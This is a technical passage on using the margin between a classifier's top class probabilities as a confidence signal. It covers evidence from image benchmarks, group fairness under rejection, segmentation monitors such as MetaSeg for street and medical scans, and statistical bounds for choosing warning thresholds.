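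Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, and the gap between any two logits with different slopes eventually grows without limit. The table shows an invented example in which the logits of three classes are 1 + 0.5α, 2 + 0.3α and −0.2α.

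| α | First logit | Second logit | Third logit | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | −4 | 3 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 51 | 32 | −20 | 19 | above 0.9999999 |

The logit margin closes as the input crosses the boundary between the first two classes, then widens without limit. The theorem shows that, for almost every starting input, the top probability approaches 1 as α grows, unless two classes have identical weights in the final region. The probability margin then approaches 1 too. Raising the temperature only increases the α required, so inputs that resemble nothing in the training data still eventually pass any margin threshold below 1.

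By contrast, Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. The theorem for ReLU networks does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit. Pearce and colleagues add that a brightened digit is still the same digit, so multiplying the pixel values is a poor way to simulate an unfamiliar image. The theorem shows that a ReLU network's margin need not shrink far from the data, but it doesn't establish how often real images get a margin that is too wide.

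### Liang and colleagues' tests on real data

Liang and colleagues measured this for EVA, a network that classifies 88.8% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. They added copies of the ImageNet images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, at the middle of five severity levels, and 17,256 photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, for which any answer counted as an error. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

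| Score | Ordinary images | Ordinary and corrupted | Ordinary and unknown objects | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Top probability | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| Entropy | 4.04 | 7.00 | 13.4 | 7.61 |
| Highest logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 |
| Distance to nearest known images | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |

The logit margin beats the top probability by only about one point in every column, and that lead is already present on ordinary images. Hekler and colleagues found EVA to be underconfident, and underconfident networks gain the most from the logit margin on familiar images. The full-coverage figures are therefore better evidence that the logit margin suits EVA than that it suits shifted inputs. Sharpening EVA's probabilities would probably have reduced the lead, because larger logits make the top probability rank images more like the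 logit margin does.

The differences are much larger among the answers with the highest scores. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, the error rate on ordinary images was 0.16% with the logit margin and 3.20% with the top probability. With unknown objects included, the rates were 1.04% and 13.1%. These results are good reason to use the logit margin with EVA when accepting only the most confident answers, especially if unknown objects are likely to appear.

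The last column gives little information about performance on foreign objects, because they make up only 1.7% of its roughly one million images. Where they make up a quarter of the images, the distance score has the lowest AURC overall. This score measures how far an image's logits are from those of known images, which is closer to what detecting a foreign object requires.

The advantage did not carry over to other data. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, and its test set includes locations absent from training. At familiar locations, the AURC was 10.2 for the logit margin and 10.0 for the top probability. With the new locations added, it was 10.0 for the logit margin and 10.1 for the top probability. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the rating, the logit margin scored 12.5 and the top probability 12.3 on familiar reviewers. With new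 reviewers added, the scores were 14.2 and 14.0.

Liang and colleagues did not test the probability margin. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network in the previous section whose top probabilities were poorly ranked, the probability margin improved results only about a quarter as much as the logit margin did. The same might be true on EVA, but we can't infer that from the table.

Liang and colleagues also shifted the points in their four-cloud problem at random. The logit margin kept its lead when each coordinate moved by up to 0.5, because most of the resulting mistakes were still near a boundary. When coordinates moved by up to 2, the classes were so thoroughly mixed that the lead disappeared at high coverage. They consider this case less worrying because nobody would deploy such a poor classifier. But a classifier that is good when deployed can become poor when conditions change, and its user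 most needs the warnings then.

Later work gives little reason to expect EVA's large gain elsewhere. The 2026 comparisons on familiar images found near-ties, and so did a study of shifted backgrounds, *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026). It tested three vision-language models without further training. These models classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a car". On NICO++, which covers 60 kinds of object in six settings, the top probability and the logit margin ranked the images almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

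### Birds on the wrong background

Sahoo and colleagues mainly studied whether rejecting images by a confidence score excludes some groups more than others. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Because the task has only two classes, both margins rank the images in the same order, so the results also apply to the probability margin.

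For each model, the researchers set a threshold meant to accept 80% of images. They defined the coverage gap as the overall coverage minus the coverage of the least accepted group, so a gap of zero means that all groups are accepted equally often. The table compares the margin with the highest logit.

| Model | Coverage gap, margin | Coverage gap, highest logit | Error rate, margin | Error rate, highest logit |
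|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | 1.5% | 3.0% |

With OpenAI CLIP, the margin accepted 80.3% of all images but only 67.0% of the least accepted group. The highest logit accepted the groups at more similar rates, but more of its accepted answers were wrong, and it did not clearly reduce the error rate in the worst group at this threshold.

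To find out what affected the margin, the researchers cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds at the same size and position. In some pictures, they replaced a land background with water or the reverse. In others, which served as controls, they replaced one land scene with another or one water scene with another. The controls were necessary because any new background may change the logits a little, even if the type of background does not matter.

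Changing the type of background moved the margin 1.67 times as much as the control change did for OpenAI CLIP, 1.56 times as much for LAION CLIP and 1.39 times as much for SigLIP. The average of the top two logits moved almost equally under both changes, with ratios between 1.04 and 1.09, so the margin depends partly on whether the background fits the bird. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of land or water, because pasting can leave visible traces and the scenes differ in other ways. The SigLIP result also missed the researchers' own standard, which required the lower end of the ratio's uncertainty range to reach 1.5.

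The background affects false alarms as well as missed errors. In 67% to 72% of pairs of correctly classified birds, the one on a matching background had a wider margin than the one on a mismatched background. A correctly classified gull is therefore more likely to trigger a warning in a forest than at sea.

The highest logit is not a general solution. On NICO++, where the groups are settings such as grass, rock and dim light, the margin's coverage gaps were smaller, at 6.1 to 9.6 points. Switching to the highest logit changed these gaps by +0.3, −2.6 and −4.3 points, but raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the highest logit with a deliberately crude alternative, mixing random noise into the margin. The noise evens out coverage by weakening the link between the score and the group, but it also makes the warnings less accurate.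 For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, the highest logit was no better than adding noise.

When the margin signals errors less reliably for some groups than for others, rejecting narrow-margin predictions can lower accuracy for a group that the classifier already handles badly. Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 birds in such a group correctly, and 20 of those correct predictions and 30 of the 40 wrong ones have wide margins. Rejecting the narrow-margin predictions leaves 20 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

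In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained networks on five collections of images and text where a misleading cue, such as the background, usually goes with the right answer. Four of the collections had two classes, so on those the confidence score ranked inputs exactly as the margin would. Average accuracy rose on all five collections as the system rejected more answers. Accuracy in the worst group fell on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Results for the worst group were mixed on Waterbirds, chest X-rays and a set of written comments labelled as toxic or not.

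The remaining collection has three classes and tests whether one sentence follows from another. Rejection helped its worst group, but it helped other groups more. When the system rejected half the answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues got better results when they kept the same score but trained networks to be about equally accurate on every group. Rejecting uncertain answers then improved accuracy in all the groups. This training requires someone to label the groups in advance, which is impossible if nobody knows what the misleading cue is.

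### What happens as the shift grows

The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 pretrained networks on four classification tasks with progressively degraded images. Artificial cloud reduced average accuracy from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five levels and 15% at the fifth. Motion blur reduced it only to 47% at its highest level. At the fifth cloud level, cloud covers the whole picture, so a useful confidence score should be low for nearly every image. But the networks were badly overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.32 and 0.82. The study concludes that rejecting the least confident answers cannot filter out confident mistakes.

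One test rejects the least confident tenth of answers and measures accuracy on the rest. It becomes uninformative under heavy cloud, where even a perfect confidence score would barely raise accuracy. If accuracy is 15% and all the rejected answers are wrong, accuracy on the rest rises only to 16.7%.

A count of confident mistakes is more informative. For each network, the study counted the corrupted images that the network misclassified with a top probability above 0.9, even though the corruption had changed its internal features more than it did for a typical image. These mistakes made up about 14% of test images for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures, and about 6% for networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Their probability margins are all above 0.80, so they would pass most margin thresholds.

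The satellite networks' features changed less overall under corruption but lost just as much useful information. A plausible explanation is that pretraining rewarded features that stay the same when an image is disturbed. The logits would then change little too, so the margin would stay wide even as the evidence for the answer disappeared. These comparisons are correlations from a single run, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

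Something similar can happen when the input contains less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini model a third as many frames from each video, and the model's confidence changed only modestly. Rejecting its less confident answers still lowered the error rate, so the score remained useful for ranking answers, but it did not reflect how much evidence the model had lost. This test did not use the margin between class probabilities.

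*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares a network's accuracy at each coverage with the accuracy a perfect ordering of the same answers would give. The shortfall grew with more severe corruption of CIFAR-10 images, and the paper concludes that rejection no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones. But the shortfall can grow even if the score ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical score that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the classifier's accuracy.

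| Classifier's accuracy | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Error rate with a perfect ordering | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.7 points |
| 60% | 66% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1 points |

The AUROC is 0.80 in both rows if ties count as half. The shortfall still grows more than fivefold because there are more wrong answers that the score can fail to filter out.

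This fits a finding by Cattelan and Silva. After they tuned the confidence score for each of their 84 ImageNet networks, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed when it could decline to answer. They report that their results held under distribution shift, and that scores that helped on familiar images also helped on shifted ones. Much of the loss under shift therefore probably comes from lower accuracy, not worse ranking. But the finding is about tuned scores on ImageNet networks, and the confident mistakes on cloudy satellite images suggest that it does not hold everywhere. Reporting AUROC at each level of shift would help separate the two causes.

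A fall in accuracy is serious for the user even if the ranking is unaffected. In the table, the error rate among predictions accepted by the same rule is more than ten times what it was before. If a threshold is chosen to limit the error rate on familiar images, as in Gogulapati's risk control, the error rate may therefore exceed that limit when conditions change.

### Deliberately altered inputs

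Changes to an image that a person would barely notice can change a network's answer. Liang and colleagues argue that a wide margin offers some protection because the image is far from a decision boundary. In their four-cloud problem, that distance is measured between the points themselves. But in a deep network, the margin reflects distance between internal features, and a small change to the pixels can move those features a long way.

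The margin also widens again once an altered input crosses the decision boundary. Suppose a cat picture has a logit margin of 3 over dog, and each step of an alteration reduces that lead by 1.5. After two steps the classes are tied. After four, dog leads by 3, so the wrong answer has as wide a margin as the right one had. A warning triggered by a narrow margin would catch an alteration that stopped just past the boundary, but someone trying to avoid the warning has no reason to stop there. Because an alteration can produce a wide margin on a wrong answer, a wide margin is not evidence that an image is unaltered.

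Changing the training can help somewhat. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on images of random noise. The networks could still be very confident on slightly altered noise, so the researchers searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections. It only sometimes lowered confidence on altered versions of the images the networks were meant to classify.

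## Studies of road scenes and medical images

The classifiers discussed so far give one answer per image. A car's camera system has to recognise many things in each image, and a program that outlines a tumour has to locate the tumour's edge. Such systems often use semantic segmentation, in which a network computes class probabilities for every pixel and labels the pixel with the most probable class. Each pixel then has its own margin, so each image produces a map of margins.

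A Cityscapes image of a street scene has about two million pixels. Nobody can act on warnings about single pixels, so a useful monitor has to combine the pixel scores into one score for each object.

### From pixel margins to object scores

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, use a method called MetaSeg, which groups neighbouring pixels with the same predicted label into segments. These segments correspond only roughly to objects. Several people standing close together may form one segment, and a person behind a pole may form two.

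MetaSeg then averages the margin over each segment. The edges need separate treatment because one class meets another there, and the margins are usually small even when the object is real. The table shows the effect on two invented square segments, both with an average margin of 0.90 inside and 0.30 along the edge.

| Segment | Interior pixels | Edge pixels | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 pixels | 9 | 16 | 0.52 |
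| 50 by 50 pixels | 2,304 | 196 | 0.85 |

The larger of two segments can have a much higher average margin merely because a smaller share of its pixels are on the edge. MetaSeg therefore calculates separate averages for the whole segment, its edge and its interior, where an interior pixel is one whose eight neighbours all belong to the segment. It does the same for entropy and also records the segment's size, the ratio of its size to its edge and its predicted class.

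MetaSeg needs hand-labelled images to learn how these features relate to mistakes. It measures overlap as the number of pixels the predicted and true objects share, divided by the number in either. If a predicted car covers 100 pixels, the true car covers 120 and they share 80, the overlap is 80/140, or 0.57. The main results use an adjusted version that doesn't penalise a segment when other correct segments cover the rest of the true object, as when a traffic light in front of a tree splits the tree in two.

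A segment with no overlap is a false object. Logistic regression combines the features to estimate the chance that a new segment is false, and linear regression estimates the amount of overlap.

### MetaSeg on street scenes

Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on 500 Cityscapes images with two versions of the same segmentation network, the accurate Xception65 and the lighter MobilenetV2. Xception65 produced 45,194 segments with at least one interior pixel, and a quarter of them (11,331) were false. The table shows the correlations of some features with overlap. The paper uses one minus the margin, so its margin correlations have the opposite sign from those in the table, for example −0.85.

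| Feature of the segment | Accurate network | Lighter network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, whole segment | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Margin, interior | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Margin, edge | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Entropy, whole segment | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Entropy, interior | −0.72 | −0.70 |
| Ratio of size to edge | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in overlap that each feature would explain by itself in a linear regression. For the accurate network, the average margin alone would explain about 73% and entropy alone 49%. All the features together explained 75%, so the others added little to the margin. For the lighter network, the margin alone would explain 72%, and all the features together explained 81%.

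Rottmann and colleagues don't explain why the margin did so much better than entropy. One likely reason is that doubt about a pixel in a street scene often concerns only two classes, such as road and pavement. An even split between two classes has a margin of 0, the lowest possible, but with 19 classes its entropy is only 24% of the maximum. Complete indecision between two classes therefore counts as only mild doubt in an average of entropies. The top probability for such a split would be 0.5, and it would probably rank most such segments much as the margin does. The study gives no separate result for the top probability, which is the standard score, so it is good evidence for the margin over entropy but not over the top probability.

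To find which features matter most for spotting false segments, the researchers used LASSO, a fitting method that starts with no features and adds them one at a time as it relaxes a penalty on their weights. The interior margin entered first and alone did better than the average entropy. Adding the edge margin and the predicted class clearly improved the results again. The full set reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.779 for entropy alone. Part of that difference comes from the segment's class, size and shape, so the difference overstates what the margin adds.

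Despite an AUROC of 0.877, MetaSeg missed 4,480 false segments at the model's standard threshold and detected 6,851. Its accuracy was 81.9%, which implies that it also flagged about 3,700 segments that were not false. Per image, that is about 14 false segments detected, 9 missed and 7 false alarms.

MetaSeg caught 85% of the false segments with the lighter network and 60% with the more accurate one. It caught more with the lighter network because it flagged about half of all segments instead of a quarter, including roughly 6,200 sound ones. Its ranking was slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.868.

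The definition of a false segment is also lenient. A large patch labelled "person" is not counted as false if even one of its pixels overlaps a real person. MetaSeg's success rate therefore measures how well it detects predicted objects that are not there at all, not real objects that are badly outlined.

### More scales and more frames

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) reviews two extensions of MetaSeg. One runs the network on several enlarged crops of the same image and measures how much the results vary. The detection of false segments and the estimates of overlap both improved by about three percentage points, but roughly half of the gain came from replacing the simple regressions with small neural networks.

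The other extension tracks each segment through a video, so that a monitor can use margins from up to ten earlier frames. An object that flickers in and out of view is more suspicious than one that stays. The researchers tested this on KITTI, a set of street recordings from Karlsruhe, using about 12,000 frames, of which 142 were labelled. The best AUROC was 0.887, five percentage points above the single-frame method with linear models, but the two methods also differed in their statistical models and features. Gradient boosting, which produced the best result, gained less from the earlier frames than a small neural network did, so the video history probably explains only part of the improvement.

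Labelling video by hand is expensive, so they also trained the monitor on labels produced by the more accurate segmentation network. With only these labels, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.864, not far below the result with human labels. A user with few labelled images could therefore fit a monitor for a light network if a better network is available to supply the labels.

### Objects that the network misses

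MetaSeg can check only the objects that a network predicts. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no "person" segment to check. The pedestrian's pixels become part of the large road segment, which counts as correct because it overlaps the real road.

Averaging the margin over a segment makes this worse. If the pedestrian covers 2,000 of a road segment's 700,000 pixels, and the margin there is 0.20 instead of 0.95, the segment's average margin falls by only 0.002. The map of pixel margins would still show a patch of low values, but not if the network labels those pixels "road" with a wide margin.

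The network can instead report people more readily, and a second step can remove the extra false detections. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) first divides each class probability by how often that class occurs at the same place in the training images. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.85 for road and 0.10 for person, and that 40% of training images show road there and 1% show a person. The results are 2.1 for road and 10 for person, so the label becomes "person". This is equivalent to the expected-cost rule with higher costs for rarer classes.

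The second step examines only the "human" segments that appear after the adjustment and do not touch a "human" segment the network had already reported. A MetaSeg-style filter keeps the segments that look real and restores the original labels for the rest. The table gives the results for 500 Cityscapes images.

| Network and rule | Missed human segments | False human segments |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, most probable class | 839 | 865 |
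| Lighter, adjusted for class frequency | 476 | 4,885 |
| Lighter, adjusted and filtered | 553 | 1,606 |
| Accurate, most probable class | 679 | 774 |
| Accurate, adjusted for class frequency | 421 | 3,003 |
| Accurate, adjusted and filtered | 508 | 1,272 |

For the lighter network, the adjustment alone added 11 false segments for each missed one it recovered. The filter reduced this ratio to 2.6, and a slightly weaker adjustment with the same filter reduced it to 1.7. Whether even 1.7 is acceptable depends on how the car responds to a falsely detected pedestrian. The filter helped least when there were few disputed segments to learn from. With the accurate network and the weakest adjustment tested, it made the ratio slightly worse.

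The filter's most important feature by far was whether the segment bordered a bicycle, since a patch labelled "human" next to a bicycle is probably a cyclist. The segment's position in the image came second. Margin and entropy were both among the ten most important of the 56 features, but their averages over the segment's edge mattered more than their averages over its interior, the opposite of the MetaSeg result. A small margin at the edge may therefore be informative for doubtful small segments, even though it is routine for ordinary ones. The importance scores divide credit among overlapping features, so they don't show how well the margin would work alone.

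A smaller experiment by Chan and colleagues comes closer to testing the probabilities alone, because its filter used only the margin, entropy and top probability. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the training images of a different class for each. On average, adjusting for class frequency recovered 340 of the 611 rare-class images that the network had missed, but added 393 false rare-class predictions. The filter removed 74% of these false predictions, along with 42% of the recovered images. The three scores therefore helped distinguish correct rare-class predictions from false ones, but far from perfectly.

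On Cityscapes, the lighter network still missed 476 human segments after the frequency adjustment and before any filtering. Finding them requires either a much stronger adjustment, which produces more false alarms, or information from another source.

Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, use a network that estimates how far away each part of the picture is. A second network uses this depth map to separate road users from the background. If it marks a region as a road user where the original network predicted only background, the system assigns the region the most probable road-user class. A filter then removes doubtful segments, as in MetaSeg.

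The researchers trained the segmentation networks on Cityscapes and also tested them on other street scenes, including roads in India and A2D2, a set of German roads that includes motorways and country roads. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of reported objects that are real and recall is the share of real objects that the system finds. With an accurate segmentation network, adding depth raised this area from 94.3% to 97.1% on Cityscapes, from 68.7% to 80.2% on A2D2, and from 84.1% to 93.9% on the Indian roads. At equal precision, the system with depth found up to 13 percentage points more of the road users in the new collections.

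With a lighter segmentation network, the same method did worse than the original on A2D2. The area fell from 48.6% to 42.2%, and recall at 80% precision fell from 58.7% to 26.9%. Retraining only the filter on about 100 A2D2 images raised the area to 82.6%. Since the networks had not changed, the problem was mainly in how the filter separated reliable segments from unreliable ones. A filter that learns from uncertainty and shape in one set of towns may therefore fail on other roads, though retraining it on a modest number of local labels can fix this. These tests evaluated the complete system and did not measure the margin separately.

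### Things on the road that belong to no class

A crate or a dog on the road may belong to none of a network's classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly across its classes when it saw such objects. They mixed ordinary street scenes with photographs of things Cityscapes does not label, in a ratio of ten to one. They then grouped pixels whose entropy exceeded a threshold into candidate objects.

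Entropy suits this first step better than the margin, because the margin cannot distinguish a tie between two classes from an even spread over all of them. For example, an entropy threshold of 70% of the maximum would flag pixels with an even spread but not those on an ordinary boundary between road and pavement. The same property probably weakened entropy in MetaSeg, but it is useful here.

The second step uses the margin as one of several features in a filter that removes false candidates. Together, the retraining and the filter cut the number of detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline. That figure doesn't isolate the margin's contribution. One of the two test sets had only 30 images, made by pasting foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes.

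### Confidence on pedestrians, cars and cyclists

A monitor based on margins works only if wrong answers tend to have narrow margins. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, measured the top probabilities of networks that sorted cropped objects into pedestrians, cars and cyclists. The crops came from a camera or from lidar, which measures distance with a laser. The researchers also showed the networks objects from other classes, such as vans, trucks and lampposts.

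These studies report top probabilities rather than margins, but an average top probability sets a lower limit on the average margin. The table gives this limit beside each average.

| Data | Wrong answers: top probability | Margin, at least | Other objects: top probability | Margin, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, camera | 0.853 | 0.706 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| KITTI, lidar | 0.874 | 0.748 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
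| Lyft, camera | 0.939 | 0.878 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Lyft, lidar | 0.914 | 0.828 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

On average, the networks were more confident about objects they had never learned than about mistakes on familiar classes. This is not very surprising, because about 94% of the other objects from KITTI were vans, trucks and trams, which resemble cars more than they resemble people or bicycles. Calling a van a car may also do little harm. The averages are still a problem for a margin threshold, because an object outside the list of classes would usually pass it.

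Melotti and colleagues replaced softmax with a calculation based on the distribution of the logits in training. In one version, the average top probability on KITTI's camera images fell to 0.359 for wrong answers and 0.397 for objects from other classes. With three classes the top probability cannot go below 0.333, so the margins average at most 0.04 and 0.10. This removes most of the confident mistakes. But the margin is useful as a warning only if it is also wider on right answers, so lower averages on errors alone do not show that the ranking has improved.

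### A stop sign on approach

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked how confidently five object detectors recognised a stop sign as a car approached. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a score. The researchers averaged the five scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance.

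This average mixes confidence with agreement among the detectors, and it is not a margin. If four detectors give 0.90 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the test fails. Most of the work used a driving simulator, followed by two drives with a real car under human control. The table shows four of the approaches.

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Average score there | Distance at which the score finally passed 0.75 |
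|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | 25.6 m | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Simulator, rain at night, same ambulance | 25.6 m | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Simulator, clear, sign altered to mislead detectors | 25.6 m | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Real car at 25 mph, person partly hiding the sign | 19 m | 0 | about 13 m |

In the first case, the car was travelling at 30 mph, so it covered the 12 metres between the stopping distance and the point of recognition in about 0.9 seconds. Across the simulations, fog and low light impaired recognition the most, especially when something also hid part of the sign.

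The score did not always rise as the car got closer. In the night-time rain, it reached 0.68 at about 17 metres and then fell to 0.55 before recovering. The other real drive was at 10 mph, again with a person in front of the sign. The score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Software that treated each frame separately might have started braking and then released the brakes. A monitor can guard against this by using the score's recent history, as the video version of MetaSeg does.

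Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement among the detectors as a sign of doubt. On the 25 mph drive, however, all five detectors failed to report the stop sign until the car was too close to stop comfortably. A warning based on disagreement would not have gone off, and neither would one based on margins, since there was no reported sign with a margin to check. All five detectors were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, which may have made them fail in the same situations.

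The simulator simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur that a real camera produces at speed. The two real drives show that such failures can happen, but two drives are far too few to estimate how often they do.

MetaSeg's nine missed false segments per image cannot be converted into dangerous events per kilometre. The 500 Cityscapes validation images come from only three German towns, and a false segment on a distant building counts as much as one in the car's path. A real car also sees each object in many frames, may have other sensors, and passes everything to software that controls braking. Estimating the rate of dangerous events would require recording what the whole car did over representative driving and whether the warning changed it.

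### Brain and retinal scans

Rottmann and colleagues also tested MetaSeg on brain scans in which networks had outlined tumours. For one network, all the features together reached an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting false segments, and entropy alone reached 0.867. The accuracy results were less impressive. A monitor that never raised a warning would have been right 88.3% of the time, because that share of the segments was sound. With all the features, MetaSeg was right 89.4% of the time, and with entropy alone it was right 88.0% of the time.

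Entropy correlated much more strongly with overlap on the scans (−0.88) than on the street scenes (−0.70). The scans have only four classes, including background, which may leave less room for entropy and the margin to differ. The study doesn't report the margin's own correlation on the scans, so its clear lead over entropy on Cityscapes may not hold for tumours. Missed objects are still a problem. About 98% of the pixels are background, and a small tumour that the network labels as background produces no segment to check.

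Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) examine the top two probabilities of a medical classifier in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*. Their network classifies cross-sectional scans of the retina as showing abnormal blood-vessel growth, swelling caused by diabetes, small deposits called drusen, or normal tissue. It misclassified 543 of 10,933 test scans, for an accuracy of 95.0%.

Sherifi and colleagues plotted the highest probability against the second-highest for each scan. In one broad group, both were between about 0.3 and 0.5, so the margin was at most about 0.2. Many errors were more confident and so less obvious, with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and less than 0.3 for the true class. Without an AUROC or a risk-coverage curve, the plots don't show how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones.

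In the published examples, one misclassified scan must have had a larger margin than one of the correctly classified scans. The network labelled a scan showing abnormal blood vessels as diabetic swelling with a probability of 0.938, so the margin was at least 0.876. The correctly classified scan had a top probability of 0.891. The other three classes shared the remaining 0.109, so its margin was at most 0.855. Any margin threshold that flagged the mistake would also have flagged this correct answer.

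Training may also have compressed the margins, because the researchers used label smoothing, which set the target margin at 0.95 even for the clearest scans. They did not check calibration, so readers cannot tell from these results what error rate a given margin implies.

The risk of error also depends heavily on the predicted class. Of the scans that the network labelled as drusen, 25% were something else, compared with 1% of those labelled normal. Two predictions with the same margin may therefore deserve different levels of trust, which fits MetaSeg's improvement when it took the predicted class into account. But the 1% includes 49 diseased scans that the network labelled normal. These may be the most harmful errors, though AUROC gives them no extra weight.

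The researchers split the data by image rather than by patient, so scans from the same person may appear in both the training and test sets. The network may then recognise features of a particular eye, which would make its accuracy and confidence look better than they would be on new patients.

The mix of diseases also differs from what a clinic would see. Only 47% of the test scans were normal. Suppose a screening programme examined 10,000 scans, of which 9,500 were normal, 300 showed drusen and 100 showed each of the other two conditions. If the network kept the same error rates for each class, it would correctly label about 288 scans as drusen and incorrectly label about 183 others as drusen, so 39% of its drusen findings would be wrong instead of 25%. The share of narrow-margin answers that are wrong can change in the same way, so a clinic would have to measure it on its own patients.

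## Setting a warning threshold and counting its alarms

A hospital or carmaker that has labelled images from its own patients or the roads its cars drive on can use them to choose the margin below which the system raises a warning. These images must be separate from the ones used to train the classifier.

The user first chooses a tolerable error rate among accepted answers, say 2%. The user then runs the classifier on the labelled images and counts the accepted answers and errors at several thresholds. The table shows invented results for 2,000 images.

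| Margin threshold | Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound on true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 1,600 | 16 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1,750 | 28 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 1,900 | 57 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The last column allows for chance variation in the number of errors, and by that standard the user should choose a threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, only 28 of the 1,750 accepted answers (1.6%) were wrong, but a classifier with a true error rate slightly above 2% could easily make that few errors.

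Suppose a threshold accepts m answers, k of them wrong, and the true error rate is b. The chance of seeing at most k errors is then the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. The bound is the value of b at which this chance falls to δ, the highest probability of a false guarantee that the user will tolerate. For a single threshold fixed in advance and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With four thresholds, any of the four guarantees could be false, so the table divides 0.05 by four and uses 0.0125 for each.

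With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For 3,000 accepted answers and a δ of 0.05, b is 0.0998%, so the user can claim an error rate of at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single error would raise the bound to 0.16%. As with the zip-code reader, the claim would be too optimistic if the user had used the same labels to pick the threshold.

### Guarantees and what they assume

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) automate the search. Their method sorts the labelled images by confidence and calculates the bound for a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the tolerated error rate, the method tries a lower threshold; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 images need 13 steps, and each uses a thirteenth of δ. The true error rate among accepted answers should then be no higher than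 the final bound, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table gives some of their results with a δ of 0.001. They measured coverage and error on images they had not used in the search.

| Images and network | Coverage at a 2% limit | Error rate | Coverage at a 5% limit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
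| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The error rate stayed below the bound in all 38 reported tests. However, the proof has a weak point because it treats every threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks each one based on the results for the labelled images at the previous threshold. A stricter calculation would divide δ among all the thresholds the search could have reached, which would lower coverage somewhat.

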